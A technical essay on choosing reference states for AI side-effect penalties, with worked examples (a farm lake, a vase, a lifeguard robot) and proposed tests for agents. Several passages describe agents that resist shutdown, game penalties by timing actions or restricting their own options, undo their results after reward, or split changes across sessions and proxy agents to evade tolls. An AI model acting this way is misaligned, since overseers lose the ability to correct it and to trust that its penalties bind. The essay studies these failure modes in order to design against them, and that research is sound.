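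For a designer, the main weakness of a baseline set by what people expect is that people get used to harm. If everyone expects a factory to pollute the river, an agent running it can keep polluting without penalty. A measure that counts gains would also penalize the agent for cleaning the river when nobody expected it to.

### What happens, or what ought to happen

Lindner and colleagues say the default should represent a safe policy, under which the AI harms neither its environment nor itself. In the comments on her post, Vika defended using the default only to filter out what would happen anyway. Designers would usually need human input for each environment to specify what ought to happen, and these methods are generally meant to avoid needing that input.

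The commenter adamShimi asked whether the method could distinguish killing someone by doing nothing from other inaction. Krakovna answered that if nobody had deployed the agent and someone died in the meantime, the death would not be part of the agent's impact. She suggested that the contrary intuition comes partly from the word "killing", which implies responsibility.

Her answer treats an idle agent as equivalent to an absent one, but the two can differ. Suppose a swimming pool replaces its human lifeguard with a robot, and the robot does nothing while a swimmer drowns. If the default is the no-op, the robot has caused no deviation. If the default is that nobody switched the robot on, the death counts against the robot, because the human lifeguard would probably have saved the swimmer. A default that only describes what would have happened can therefore reflect a duty the agent took over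 from someone else.

A default based on the world without the robot cannot account for a duty that nobody performed before. Suppose a pool never had a lifeguard and its owner buys a robot to save swimmers. If the robot stays idle and a swimmer drowns, this default does not count the death as harm, because the swimmer would have drowned without the robot too. To count it, the designer needs a default that includes the duty, such as the behaviour of a competent lifeguard.

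The effect of this choice is easy to calculate with the definition of harm in Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They define the harm of a decision $d_1$ relative to a default $d_0$ as

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; Y_{d_0} - Y_{d_1})\big],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the person does well and 0 otherwise. (In the paper, the expectation is the agent's own.) Suppose a medical agent withholds a drug. With the drug 70% of patients recover, and without it 20% do, all of whom would also have recovered with it. If the default is to give the drug, withholding it has a harm of 0.5. If the default is to withhold it, the harm is 0.

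adamShimi also proposed a way to avoid choosing a default in the car example, by comparing each option with the current state. Killing a pedestrian should then count as a bigger change than braking. Turner liked this comparison, which is the previous-state reference, but warned that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is on now and could stay on, so letting someone switch it off would count as a large loss.

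Turner responded to the idea of using what should happen as the default by asking how anyone would know what that is. A designer who knew this for every attribute would not need to tell the agent to keep everything else the same. But an agent's duties are usually much easier to list than everything it should leave alone. The pool's owner can put saving swimmers in the robot's objective and keep a default that only describes what would happen to everything else. This does not work if the system may have to carry out the default, as in Chen's proposal. In that case, the default itself has to be safe, as Lindner and colleagues require.

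Separating two uses of a reference can also ease the conflict. Marklund and colleagues note that research on side effects uses a reference to measure impact and constrain behaviour, whereas they use the no-agent future to judge performance. They judge by what people actually want, so an agent gets credit for improving on a bad no-agent future. A penalty for every deviation from that future would discourage the improvement. The pool's owner could therefore use the no-agent future to limit what the robot does to the rest of the building, and judge its rescues against those of a competent lifeguard.

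## Estimating what would have happened without the agent

Once an agent acts, no one can observe what would have happened if it had done nothing. A designer who uses either inaction reference therefore has to estimate the reference state, and the penalty counts any error in the estimate as a change the agent made.

Suppose the designer believes the lake falls by 1.5 units a day on its own, when it really falls by 2. The estimated inaction reference on day 30 is then 55 instead of 40. An idle agent is penalized for a deviation of 15 that it didn't cause, and it can avoid the penalty by importing 0.5 units a day, which is interference. If the designer instead believes the lake falls by 2.5 units a day, the estimated reference is 25, and the agent can draw 15 units over the month without penalty.

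### Where the estimate can come from

The most reliable estimate comes from an exact simulator. The designer copies the starting state and runs the copy forward without the agent, as *SafeLife 1.0* does for scoring. This requires the complete starting state and the exact rules of the environment, which a designer has for a computer game but rarely for anything else.

In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues avoided the need for an exact model of the no-op. Their agents recorded what happened whenever they took the no-op and sampled from those records to build the reference. Where an agent had not yet tried the no-op, the method assumed that the state would stay the same. The results were similar to those with an exact model.

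Those agents trained for at least 50,000 episodes in small grids, so they had many chances to try the no-op. An agent managing a farm can't repeat a day. Suppose it has done nothing on only one day, when the lake fell from 100 to 98. It has never tried the no-op at 98, so under the same method the reference stays at 98 for the rest of the month, and the agent has a reason to pump water in. A model that generalizes from one lake level to another would do better, but how far the pattern extends would be a guess. Trying the no-op can also be dangerous, since on the winding road the agent would have to crash to learn what the no-op does.

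Designers often have only records of what people or machines did. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a proposal for robots that handle objects, sets out when such records reveal the effect of an action. Two of its conditions are especially easy to break. The records must include anything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, and they must contain examples of each action in the circumstances that matter.

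Suppose wet and dry days are equally common, and the lake falls by 1 on wet days and 3 on dry days. In past years the farmer read the forecast, drew water on dry days and did nothing on wet ones. The records include the pumping and the lake levels but not the forecast. On days when the farmer did nothing, the lake fell by 1, so a model trained on these records predicts a level of 70 on day 30 instead of about 40. An idle agent is then penalized for a fall of 30 that it did not cause. If the farmer had drawn water only on wet days, the same method would predict a level of 10, and the agent could take 30 units without penalty.

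Adding the forecast to the records removes the hidden cause, but the records still include no dry day on which the farmer did nothing. Unless the designer already knows how pumping affects the level, someone has to leave the pump off on a few dry days to find out.

### A visitor who knocks over the vase

Even a perfect model does not give a single reference state when chance affects the world. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is in a room with a vase when a person walks in, who knocks the vase over 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere with the person in those cases, and should not break the vase in the other 90%.

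Let an intact vase count as 1 and a broken one as 0. The designer could compare the actual vase's value with the average over all possible visits, which is 0.9. Or the designer could replay the same random draw, so that a visitor who is clumsy in the actual history is also clumsy in the reference. The table shows the deviations if the measure counts changes in both directions.

| Visitor | What the agent does | Vase | Deviation from the average | Deviation with the draw replayed |
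|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy (10%) | stands by | broken | 0.9 | 0 |
| Clumsy (10%) | protects the vase | intact | 0.1 | 1 |
| Careful (90%) | stands by | intact | 0.1 | 0 |
| Careful (90%) | breaks the vase | broken | 0.9 | 1 |

With the average as the reference, the agent has a reason to stop a clumsy visitor, because keeping the vase intact reduces the deviation from 0.9 to 0.1. It also has a reason to turn every visitor away, because standing by has an expected deviation of $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, while keeping everyone out has a deviation of 0.1. This reason remains if only losses count, since the expected deviation is then 0.09 for standing by and 0 for keeping everyone out.

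When the draw is replayed, standing by never produces a deviation, and keeping everyone out produces an expected deviation of 0.1. The agent can still break the vase without penalty if the visitor would have broken it anyway.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest refining their definition of interference so that the default policy has to be the best policy for every fixed random seed. The seed is the number that determines all the random draws in a simulation. They add that it is unclear how to do this outside simulators.

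### Replaying the same draw

Reusing a seed does not always give each event the same random number, even inside a simulator. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* that many programs take random numbers from one fixed sequence as they need them. Their example adds a placebo vaccine to a simulated epidemic. The placebo protects nobody, but the program uses an extra random number each time it checks whether the vaccine worked, so later events receive different numbers and the epidemic takes a different course.

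The same can happen in the room with the vase. Suppose the sequence begins 0.62, 0.05, and the visitor knocks the vase over if the number is below 0.1. Without the agent, the visitor gets 0.62 and the vase survives. If the program uses 0.62 to decide whether the agent's wheels slip, the visitor gets 0.05, and the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase.

Buffalo and colleagues address this by computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, so that its place in the sequence no longer matters. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, found that aligning the draws also reduced the number of simulations needed for a given precision, in some applications more than tenfold. But some events occur in only one of the two histories. If a vaccine saves someone who later has children,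 the children's lives have no counterpart in the history where that person died.

A designer can't rerun the real world with the same random seed, but can sometimes measure the random events that affected the outcome. If the lake's level depends on rain and the agent cannot affect the rain, the designer can measure the rainfall with a gauge and apply the same amount to the reference. A visitor's clumsiness is harder to measure, and if the agent turned the visitor away, nobody can observe whether the vase would have survived.

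### Two models that fit the same data

More data would not solve this problem. Yang and colleagues prove it with two models of what happens after an agent acts or waits. In both, $U$ is a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero.

| | Outcome if the agent acts | Outcome if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $U$ | $U$ |
| Model 2 | $U$ | $-U$ |

The bell curve is symmetric, so $U$ and $-U$ have the same distribution. Both models therefore give the same outcome probabilities for each action, and an average effect of zero. No experiment can distinguish them, because each trial reveals the outcome of only one action. But if the agent acts and the outcome is 1.5, waiting would have led to 1.5 under Model 1 and $-1.5$ under Model 2, so the deviation is 0 or 3 depending on the model.

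Something similar could happen with the vase. Suppose trials show that it breaks on 10% of visits whether or not an agent is cleaning the room. The agent may never change whether the vase breaks, or it may startle some visitors into breaking it and slow down an equal number who would otherwise have knocked it over. So the share of visits on which the agent causes a breakage could be anything from 0 to 10%.

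A reference defined by a single counterfactual history therefore depends on an assumption about how chance events in one history carry over to the other. Designers cannot test that assumption with data unless the world is deterministic or they can measure the chance events. This problem affects both inaction references whenever they compare particular outcomes. It remains when designers use a simulator, because the programmer built the assumption into the code, and two simulators with identical probabilities could give different answers about whether the same agent broke the vase.

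A designer can instead calculate the range of answers that fit the data. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) derive such bounds in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, allowing both for sampling error and for all the causal models that could have produced the same probabilities. In one grid world, they estimated the value of a policy from runs of a different policy. The true value was 333. The bounds averaged 183 and 398 with 10,000 recorded runs, and 241 and 389 with a million. With the exact probabilities, they were still 249 and 387, so more data could not close the gap. The bounds also rely on two assumptions that rule out unintuitive counterfactuals. Without these assumptions, the range is often too wide to be useful.

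Choosing one causal model to get a single estimate instead of a range can lead to worse decisions. On the same grid, Lally and colleagues compared plans by their worst-case value across all the compatible models. Plans made with the bounds averaged 283, compared with 227 for plans that assumed one widely used model.

A designer could base a side-effect penalty on the smallest deviation in the range, which avoids penalizing the agent for changes it didn't cause but misses more harm. Using the largest deviation has the opposite effect.

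### When every action changes the weather

A single counterfactual history can also mislead in a world without chance. In a chaotic system, small differences grow until two histories have little in common. Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty based on either inaction reference is then heavy for everything the agent does, even moving around. The agent does nothing unless the designer reduces the penalty weight so far that the penalty no longer prevents real side effects.

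Suppose the farm agent's task is worth 20. Any action changes next month's weather, which adds 50 to the deviation. The agent could also gain 5 by draining a pond, which adds another 10. The agent will work only if $50\lambda < 20$, so the designer must set the penalty weight $\lambda$ below 0.4. The penalty for draining the pond is then less than 4, which is below the gain of 5, so the agent drains it. If its actions didn't affect the weather, a weight of 1 would protect the pond and still let the agent work.

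Agents that predict better have a stronger incentive to do nothing. An agent that can't forecast the weather expects much the same weather whatever it does, whereas one with a powerful physics engine can foresee how its actions would change the weather. Lindner and colleagues reject keeping agents ignorant, because an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions to avoid side effects. They add that the environment's sensitivity to the agent's actions matters less when it is limited to unusual ones, such as firing a weapon, since the agent can do most tasks without them.

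Tuning the weight may not reveal a safe setting. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that a single reduction could take the AI from inaction to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe setting, since people may react to the mere fact that the AI acted.

### Comparing probabilities in a coarse description

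Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate a possible remedy with a very close election. An AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes for Alice partly because of getting apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. If we compare the history with the AI to the history without it, the AI caused the result. But nobody could have predicted this effect, and Alice was about as likely to win with the AI as without it.

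They therefore compare probabilities. Their penalty $R$, introduced earlier, is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values of many coarse variables. The variables have to be coarse because an exact description of the world would include whether the AI was in it, so no exact state could occur both with and without the AI. The description needs millions or billions of variables so that a powerful AI cannot transform the world without disturbing some of them.

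Lindner and colleagues object that coarse variables do not remove chaos, since differences in weather affect them too. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem as long as the agent's actions do not change the range of likely weather. Lindner and colleagues suggest a similar comparison that averages over all disturbances the agent did not cause, but in 2021 they knew of no method that implemented it.

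Taking the maximum over combinations can hide large changes. Suppose there are ten variables, each equally likely to be high or low without the AI, so each combination has probability 1/1024. If the AI forces one variable to be high and leaves the rest to chance, half the combinations rise to 2/1024 and the others fall to zero. $R$ is only 1/1024, even though the AI fully controls one variable. Comparing that variable alone gives a change of 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work, and a description with billions of variables seems to need one.

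Comparing probabilities avoids the false charges in the vase example, which came from comparing one actual outcome with an average. If the agent stands by, the vase has a 10% chance of breaking, the same as without the agent, so the difference is zero. Suitable data can also reveal these probabilities, since Yang and colleagues' two models agree on all of them. But the comparison can miss harm in individual cases. An agent could turn every visitor away and break the vase itself one time in ten, and the probability would still be 10%. Including the visitors' movements in the description would reveal this particular agent's interference.

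Turner and colleagues' penalty and the one in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* each already use the difference between two expected values, neither of which depends on what would have happened in one particular history.

*SafeLife 1.0* compares distributions when it scores agents. Using the 1,000 states sampled from each run, it calculates how often each type of cell appears at each position. It then measures how far the cells would have to move to turn one pattern into the other. This distance is small when cells shift only slightly or when two chaotic regions have similar densities. Even so, two runs without any agent differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. This error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

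*SafeLife 1.0* saves computing time by taking its samples from successive states of a single run. This works only if the world keeps returning to the same typical states, so it fails for a lake whose water level is steadily falling.

### Learning only what an action changes

The lake's natural fall cancels out of the deviation from the inaction reference, so the designer can calculate that deviation from the agent's pumping records without predicting the fall.

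Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, apply a similar idea to worlds where nobody knows the effects of actions in advance. Most models that agents use for planning predict the whole future. Theirs predicts only how the future after each action differs from the average over all the available actions:

$$\kappa(s,a) = F(s,a) - \sum_b \rho(b \mid s)\,F(s,b).$$

$F(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of outcomes over future steps if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows a fixed policy. The weights $\rho$ add up to 1, so anything that happens whatever the agent does cancels out. If the no-op is one of the actions, then $\kappa(s,a) - \kappa(s,\varnothing) = F(s,a) - F(s,\varnothing)$, which is the comparison a stepwise penalty needs. For an inaction rollout, the fixed policy would have to be the no-op, but Chen and colleagues used random actions.

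The model was trained by copying a simulated state and running one branch for each possible first action. All the branches used the same random draws and the same later actions, so chance events that the agent could not affect cancelled exactly when the branches were compared. Suppose the lake's daily fall varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5. A designer using independent draws would need 200 pairs of runs to measure the effect of a day's pumping with a standard error of 0.5, whereas a single pair with shared draws would give the exact effect.

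Chen and colleagues tested the model on four simulated machines. Every observation included background motion that the agent could not influence. They compared the model with one of the same size that predicted the whole future. An effect error of 0 is perfect, and a model that predicted no effect from any action would score 1. The table also shows how often each model picked the best first action for goals it had not seen in training.

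| Machine | Effect error, difference only | Effect error, whole future | Best action, difference only | Best action, whole future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.000007 | 1.22 | 99.98% | 25% |
| Reaching arm | 0.04 | 1.04 | 96% | 26% |
| Running cheetah | 0.45 | 1.02 | 64% | 27% |
| Walker | 1.05 | 1.65 | 31% | 30% |

The whole-future model estimated effects less accurately than a model that assumed actions had no effect, so a penalty based on its estimates would have contained more error than information. The difference model did far better on the first two machines but failed on the walker. Chen and colleagues attribute this failure to an internal representation too small for such complex motion.

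These experiments looked only 12 steps ahead and did not measure side effects. Training also requires an environment that the designer can reset to the same state and rerun with the same random draws, which is possible in some software systems but not on a farm. Chen and colleagues outline, but have not tested, a version that learns from ordinary records. They also warn that the model leaves out information that may matter for safety monitoring. At the lake, for example, it could estimate the effect of the agent's pumping without showing that a dam was leaking.

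## Deciding when to reset the reference

If a designer thinks the lake falls by 1.5 units a day but it really falls by 2, the inaction reference will be 5 units too high after ten days and 15 too high after thirty. The error stays small if the designer keeps restarting the rollout from the lake's actual level. Each restart resets the reference, and the designer has to choose how often to do this.

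If the last reset before step $t$ was at step $\tau$, the reference is

$$b_t = T_\varnothing^{\,t-\tau}(s_\tau).$$

With no resets, $\tau$ is always 0 and the formula gives the inaction reference. With a reset at every step, $\tau = t-1$ and it gives the stepwise inaction reference.

### How small permitted changes build up

A reset also renews the agent's allowance. Suppose the tolerance is $\varepsilon$ and the designer resets every $m$ steps in a run of $N$ steps. In each of the $N/m$ periods the agent may finish up to $\varepsilon$ below the reference, and the next period starts from wherever it finished. A shortfall in the lake neither grows nor shrinks by itself, so by the end of the run the permitted shortfall is

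$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{N}{m}.$$

With a tolerance of 1 and a reset every ten days, the agent can bring the lake to 79 on day 10 instead of 80. The next rollout starts at 79 and reaches 59 on day 20, when the lake may be at 58. The last rollout reaches 38 on day 30, when the lake may be at 37. The table compares this with the two extremes. Its last column shows the largest error in the reference if the designer believes the lake falls by 1.5 a day.

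| Reset | Periods | Lowest permitted level on day 30 | Largest error from the wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 39 | 15 |
| Every ten days | 3 | 37 | 5 |
| Every day | 30 | 10 | 0.5 |

A tolerance of 1/30 would keep the total shortfall to 1 unit even with daily resets, but the agent could no longer borrow a unit one day and return it the next. Another option is to keep the day-0 reference as a second limit. For example, this limit could forbid further net draws once the total shortfall reaches 2 units, without requiring the agent to return anything.

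Frequent resets are most harmful when damage builds up in small amounts. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), 19 language models edited documents through ten pairs of instructions. The second instruction in each pair reversed the first, so a perfect editor would have finished with the original document. GPT 5.4's average similarity to the original was 94.3 out of 100 after one pair and 71.5 after ten. No single pair lowered that average by more than 5.7 points, so a check that reset the reference after each pair would have shown only modest average losses.

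Individual runs declined less gradually. About 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss came from pairs that each lowered a document's score by at least 10 points, and a check after each pair could catch those. Smaller losses account for about 5 of the 28.5 points lost. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which has coding agents extend their own programs, found a steadier decline. The average number of functions with many branches rose from 3.6 to 23.7 over the course of a problem, and in one run a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. New features account for some of that growth, but you can see the trend only by looking back over many steps.

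### Resets that help a model move further

Developers who train language models with rewards often want this build-up. They commonly penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much its output probabilities have changed. With penalty weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer $a$ by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$, where $r(a)$ is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the developer then makes that policy the new reference and trains again, the same factor applies a second time. After $i$ rounds,

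$$\pi_i(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{\,i\,r(a)/\beta}.$$

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is also the best policy for a single round with the weight cut to $\beta/i$, so ten rounds allow as much movement as one round with a penalty one tenth as strong.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that without resets, the penalty can come to dominate training until the model hardly changes. Weakening the penalty may not help, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues explain in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026). With a weak penalty and a fixed reference, the model can almost stop producing the best answers early in training and then take a very long time to recover them. A strong penalty prevents this but keeps the model far from the optimum. They prove that a strong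 penalty with repeated resets can reach the optimum through a series of small moves.

The measured benefits of resets vary. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model to summarize posts, resets raised the share of its summaries that beat a reference summary from 62% to 78%, and no fixed penalty weight did as well. On a broader set of instructions, resets slightly helped the smallest of three models but did worse than a fixed reference on the other two.

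These developers reset the reference because they want the model to end up far from where it started, but a designer usually wants the attributes that an objective leaves out to stay close to their starting values.

### Leaving old changes alone

For side effects, the main benefit of a reset is that the agent need not undo a change that people have come to rely on. By day 5 the farm agent had taken 12 units too many, and by day 20 the neighbour had built a dock on the lower shoreline. If the reference is reset on day 10, the agent has a reason to return the water only until then. If it hasn't done so, the new rollout starts from the actual level of 68 and reaches 48 on day 20. This matches the lake's actual level that day, so the agent has no reason to return the water and flood the dock.

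The interval between resets should be longer than the agent needs to clean up and shorter than other people need to adapt to what it leaves behind. An agent that opens a door on its way out needs a few seconds to close it, while a neighbour needs weeks to build a dock. Where people adapt as fast as the agent can clean up, no interval meets both conditions.

A fixed schedule gives the agent a reason to time its actions. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit per day and a reset every ten days, a unit drawn on the first day of a period costs $10\lambda$, because it is missing on all ten days. A unit drawn on the last day costs only $\lambda$. If water is worth $5\lambda$ a unit to the crops, the agent leaves the lake alone for most of the period and draws heavily just before the reset. The designer can prevent this with a rolling window, which always starts from the state $m$ steps ago:

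$$b_t = T_\varnothing^{\,m}(s_{t-m}).$$

Each unit drawn then costs $10\lambda$ whatever the day, except near the end of the run.

### Comparing with the previous step

The previous-state reference, $b_t = s_{t-1}$, also resets at every step but does not roll forward. At the lake, it requires the agent to keep today's level equal to yesterday's, so $r_t = d_t + 2$ and the agent interferes, as with the initial-state reference. But the agent never has to make up for past losses. If the lake has already fallen to 78 on day 5, the agent only has to hold it there, whereas the initial-state reference would make it import another 22 units to get back to 100. An exact constraint that counts changes in both directions even forbids the agent from replacing what it took on earlier days.

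Resetting the reference daily is more useful with a tolerance, which limits how fast an attribute can change. With a tolerance of 2 units a day, the lake can fall at its natural rate, but the agent has to replace whatever it draws. The initial-state reference needed a tolerance of 60 to permit the same fall, which let the agent take 58 units on the first day. The daily limit works only if the natural change is steady. If the lake falls by 1 unit on wet days and 3 on dry ones, the agent may take a unit on every wet day and must import one on every dry day.

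Turner objected that this reference would make an agent avoid shutdown. In the comments on Vika's post, adamShimi found this puzzling and replied that letting itself be shut down seemed to be the agent's lowest-impact option, since resisting would go against someone else's will.

The two assumed different measures. In the off-switch example, the auxiliary goal is worth about 250 while the agent can still disable the switch and 0 after shutdown. If the measure is attainable utility, accepting shutdown therefore causes a deviation of about 250, and disabling the switch causes almost none. If the designer measured only the lake's level, being switched off would make little difference, although an agent that had to keep importing water to hold the level would still have a reason to stay on.

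### Resetting when the task pays a reward

A designer can also tie resets to events. Vika suggests restarting the inaction reference whenever the agent receives a task reward, so that a rescued vase becomes part of the default.

The reference starts at the rewarded state and rolls forward from there under the no-op. Krakovna made this point when she corrected a newsletter summary of her post. If the designer froze the reference at the rewarded state, every later change in the world would count against the agent.

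The proposal also needs an inaction rollout at each reset and at the end of the run. Suppose an agent goes to the store, leaves the front door open, and collects its reward before the wind has knocked over the vase. Without a rollout, the reset would make the open door part of the reference, and the agent would receive no penalty when the vase broke. With a rollout, the agent compares the future from its actual state with the future in which it stayed at home, and receives the penalty $p$ for the vase. It can avoid $p$ by closing the door before it collects the reward, which the stepwise reference gave it no reason to do. The same reasoning applies to the red light, because the car earns its reward only at B, and until then the reference is a car that never left A.

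Krakovna assumes that rewards are rare and that the designer adds no small rewards for partial progress. The farm example shows why these assumptions matter. If the agent receives a reward each day for that day's growth, the reference resets daily, and with a tolerance of 1 the lake may fall to 10. If it receives one reward for the whole harvest on day 30, the lake may fall only to 39, although the lake and its users are the same in both cases. An agent that can split one delivery into ten also gets ten allowances instead of one. The post does not test the idea experimentally.

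### Resetting when a person checks in

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive scheme, the reference resets each time a person gives the robot a new proxy objective. At regular check-ins, the person looks at the state and chooses again which attributes the objective will name. Until the next check-in, the robot must hold every other attribute at the value it had at the last one.

The person names two attributes each time, the most sensitive and the least sensitive. The sensitivity of attribute $i$ is

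$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is roughly how much true utility a little more of the attribute adds for the resources it uses. The robot then moves resources from the attribute where they do least good to the one where they do most.

In the content-recommendation example, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. The person first names revenue and diversity. The robot does best by setting these two to 5 while holding the others fixed, which raises the total to 18. At the next check-in, the person names engagement quality and well-being. The robot sets those to 5 as well, and the total reaches 20, the highest possible.

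Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the scheme always converges to an optimum in their model, assuming that $U$ is concave (extra amounts add less and less), that $C$ is convex (extra amounts cost more and more), and that both are smooth:

1. Between check-ins, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility, so utility never falls.
2. Utility has a maximum, and a quantity that never falls and cannot exceed a maximum must converge.
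3. At the limit, all the sensitivities are equal and no resources are left over. Otherwise the person could name two attributes that would raise utility further.
4. Let $\alpha$ be the common sensitivity at the limit $s^*$. For any other feasible state $s'$, the shapes of $U$ and $C$ give
$$U(s') - U(s^*) \le \alpha\,\big(C(s') - C(s^*)\big) \le 0,$$
so no feasible state is better.

If the robot lets unmentioned attributes drift, utility can fall between check-ins, so the first step of the argument for convergence fails and the argument no longer applies. Suppose all four attributes have reached 5 and well-being then falls by 1 between check-ins without the robot causing it. Utility drops from 20 to 19. The person can name well-being and revenue at the next check-in and get back to 20, but well-being then falls again, and utility keeps moving between 19 and 20. If the robot instead holds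 every attribute fixed, it has to counteract all drift until the person returns, including drift that people welcome.

The check-in still provides information that a scheduled reset lacks, because the person can decide whether to accept what has changed. That depends on the person noticing the change and on the robot leaving them free to change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the second condition key to their interactive approach.

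### What the agent has to remember

Another reason Krakovna gives for choosing the stepwise reference is that its penalty has the Markov property, meaning the designer can compute it from the latest step without knowing how the agent got there. Standard reinforcement learning methods rely on this property because they learn one value for each state.

Under the inaction reference, the lake's level alone does not determine the penalty. At a level of 80, for example, the deviation is 0 on day 10 but 10 on day 5. The simplest fix is to include the day in the state. With periodic or event-based resets, the agent also needs a record of the state at the last reset.

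One of the two alternatives Vika suggests is to draw a single state at random from the inaction rollout as the reference. The reference then no longer changes over time, but this brings interference back at the lake. If the state drawn is from day 12, the reference is 76 for the whole month, and the agent has a reason to start importing water once the lake has fallen to that level.

The other option is to compute one penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's whole policy with a rollout of doing nothing. Both rollouts include the same natural fall, so it cancels out. When a reader asked how this would make learning easier, Krakovna suggested choosing a random number of steps and comparing the states the two rollouts reach after that many steps. She acknowledged that this needs a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout needs only a model of the no-op.

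### An agent that restricts itself

Stuart Armstrong raised a different problem with penalties of this kind in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020). They can make an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that it would give up some reward now to limit its own choices later. His argument covers the initial state, inaction and stepwise inaction references.

In Armstrong's example, a robot earns $r$ for reaching a blue button eight steps away. It is penalised for changes in its attainable utility for one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button, which is worth $p$. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, and its direct route to the blue button passes within three steps of the red one. The stepwise penalty counts both the increase in attainable utility as the robot approaches the red button and the decrease as it walks away, for a total of $2p(\gamma^3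 - \gamma^7)$.

Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for the next $n$ turns, where $n$ is more than 30. The block makes the auxiliary goal harder to reach, which costs $p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{n+3})$ once. After that, walking to the blue button costs nothing extra, because the robot's position no longer affects how soon it could reach the red one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $p = 1$, $r = 2$ and $n = 31$, the direct route is worth 0.36 without the block and 0.41 with it. The robot would therefore pay up to about 0.05 for the restriction, although it never intended to go south. (With $\gamma = 0.99$, a block this long costs more than it saves, but a shorter one can still pay.)

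The initial-state and inaction references both compare the robot with one that stayed seven steps from the red button. The penalty at distance $n$ is $p\,|\gamma^7 - \gamma^n|$, so the robot can gain by making itself unable to reach the red button in fewer than seven turns.

Two days later, in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Armstrong concluded that resetting at every step does not cause the inconsistency. It arises because attainable utility depends on the best the agent *could* do, so the agent can change the measurement by changing its own options. If the measure and the reference do not depend on the agent's available actions, the penalty is an ordinary reward based on states, and the agent gains nothing by restricting itself. The absolute difference in lake levels meets this condition however often the reference is reset.

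Armstrong added that a designer can describe the blocked robot as having fewer actions, or as being in a new state where "go south" has the same effect as waiting. Under the second description the robot counts as consistent, though its behavior is the same. A commenter suggested having an outside system compute the penalty as if the robot were still unrestricted, so that blocking itself would not reduce the penalty.

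## Testing a chosen reference, with software agents as the case

Each reference state can give an agent bad incentives, and a designer can build situations that expose them before anyone relies on the agent. It helps to run each test with the penalty, without the penalty, and with an agent that only follows the default policy. The run without the penalty shows whether the agent already had the fault. The default-policy run should show no deviation from either inaction reference, provided both histories contain the same chance events. If it shows a deviation under that condition, the estimate of the reference is wrong.

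### Five tests in order

The first test removes the task by setting its reward to zero, then places the agent in a world that changes by itself, where the agent can easily stop the change. If the agent stops it, the agent is interfering. The initial-state reference fails this test, as it did when the idle farm agent kept pumping water into the lake. The inaction and stepwise references should pass, and if one of them fails, the likely cause is a bad estimate.

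The next test is to restore the task and let the run continue after the agent has collected its reward, which exposes an agent that undoes its own result. The vase on the conveyor belt is a test of this kind, but the vase was already there at the start, so the initial-state reference passes. A task that creates something new is harder. Suppose the agent earns a single reward for booking a meeting room, and the penalty covers the whole state, including the booking. The booking differs from the starting state for as long as it exists, so the agent has a reason to collect the reward and then cancel. The inaction reference creates the same incentive, since nobody would have booked the room without the agent. A designer should therefore test one task that preserves something and one that creates something. A task that requires a temporary file is also worth including, because the stepwise reference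 gives the agent no reason to delete the file afterwards.

The next test adds a delayed harm that the agent can still prevent, such as the wind knocking over the vase if the front door stays open. The run has to last until the harm would occur. The test needs two versions, one where the agent can do its task without setting the harm in motion and one where it can't. The stepwise reference can pass the first version if it uses inaction rollouts, but it fails the second. The initial-state and inaction references should pass both.

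The next test adds an off switch, which the agent can disable, and a shutdown scheduled before the agent can finish its task. This exposes an agent that resists correction.

The last test is to run the agent for a long time in a setting that rewards small permitted changes. Measuring the total change from the first day, whatever reference the agent uses, exposes the slow build-up that frequent resets of the reference allow.

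A designer can also charge for the total directly. Chen proves that one form of toll removes any gain from splitting a large change into small ones. Let $E_t$ be the agent's cumulative exposure at step $t$, such as all the money it has paid out, and let $\Phi$ convert exposure into a toll. Each action costs the increase in $\Phi$ that it causes, so the tolls over a run of $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(E_{t+1}) - \Phi(E_t)\big) = \Phi(E_T) - \Phi(E_0).$$

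The total depends only on where the exposure starts and ends. But the proof applies only within a boundary the contract defines, such as one company and one time window. Chen warns that the proof does not automatically cover new sessions or proxy agents, so the long test should include restarts and a second account.

The table gives the expected outcomes if the estimate of the reference is accurate and the penalty is large enough to affect the agent's choices.

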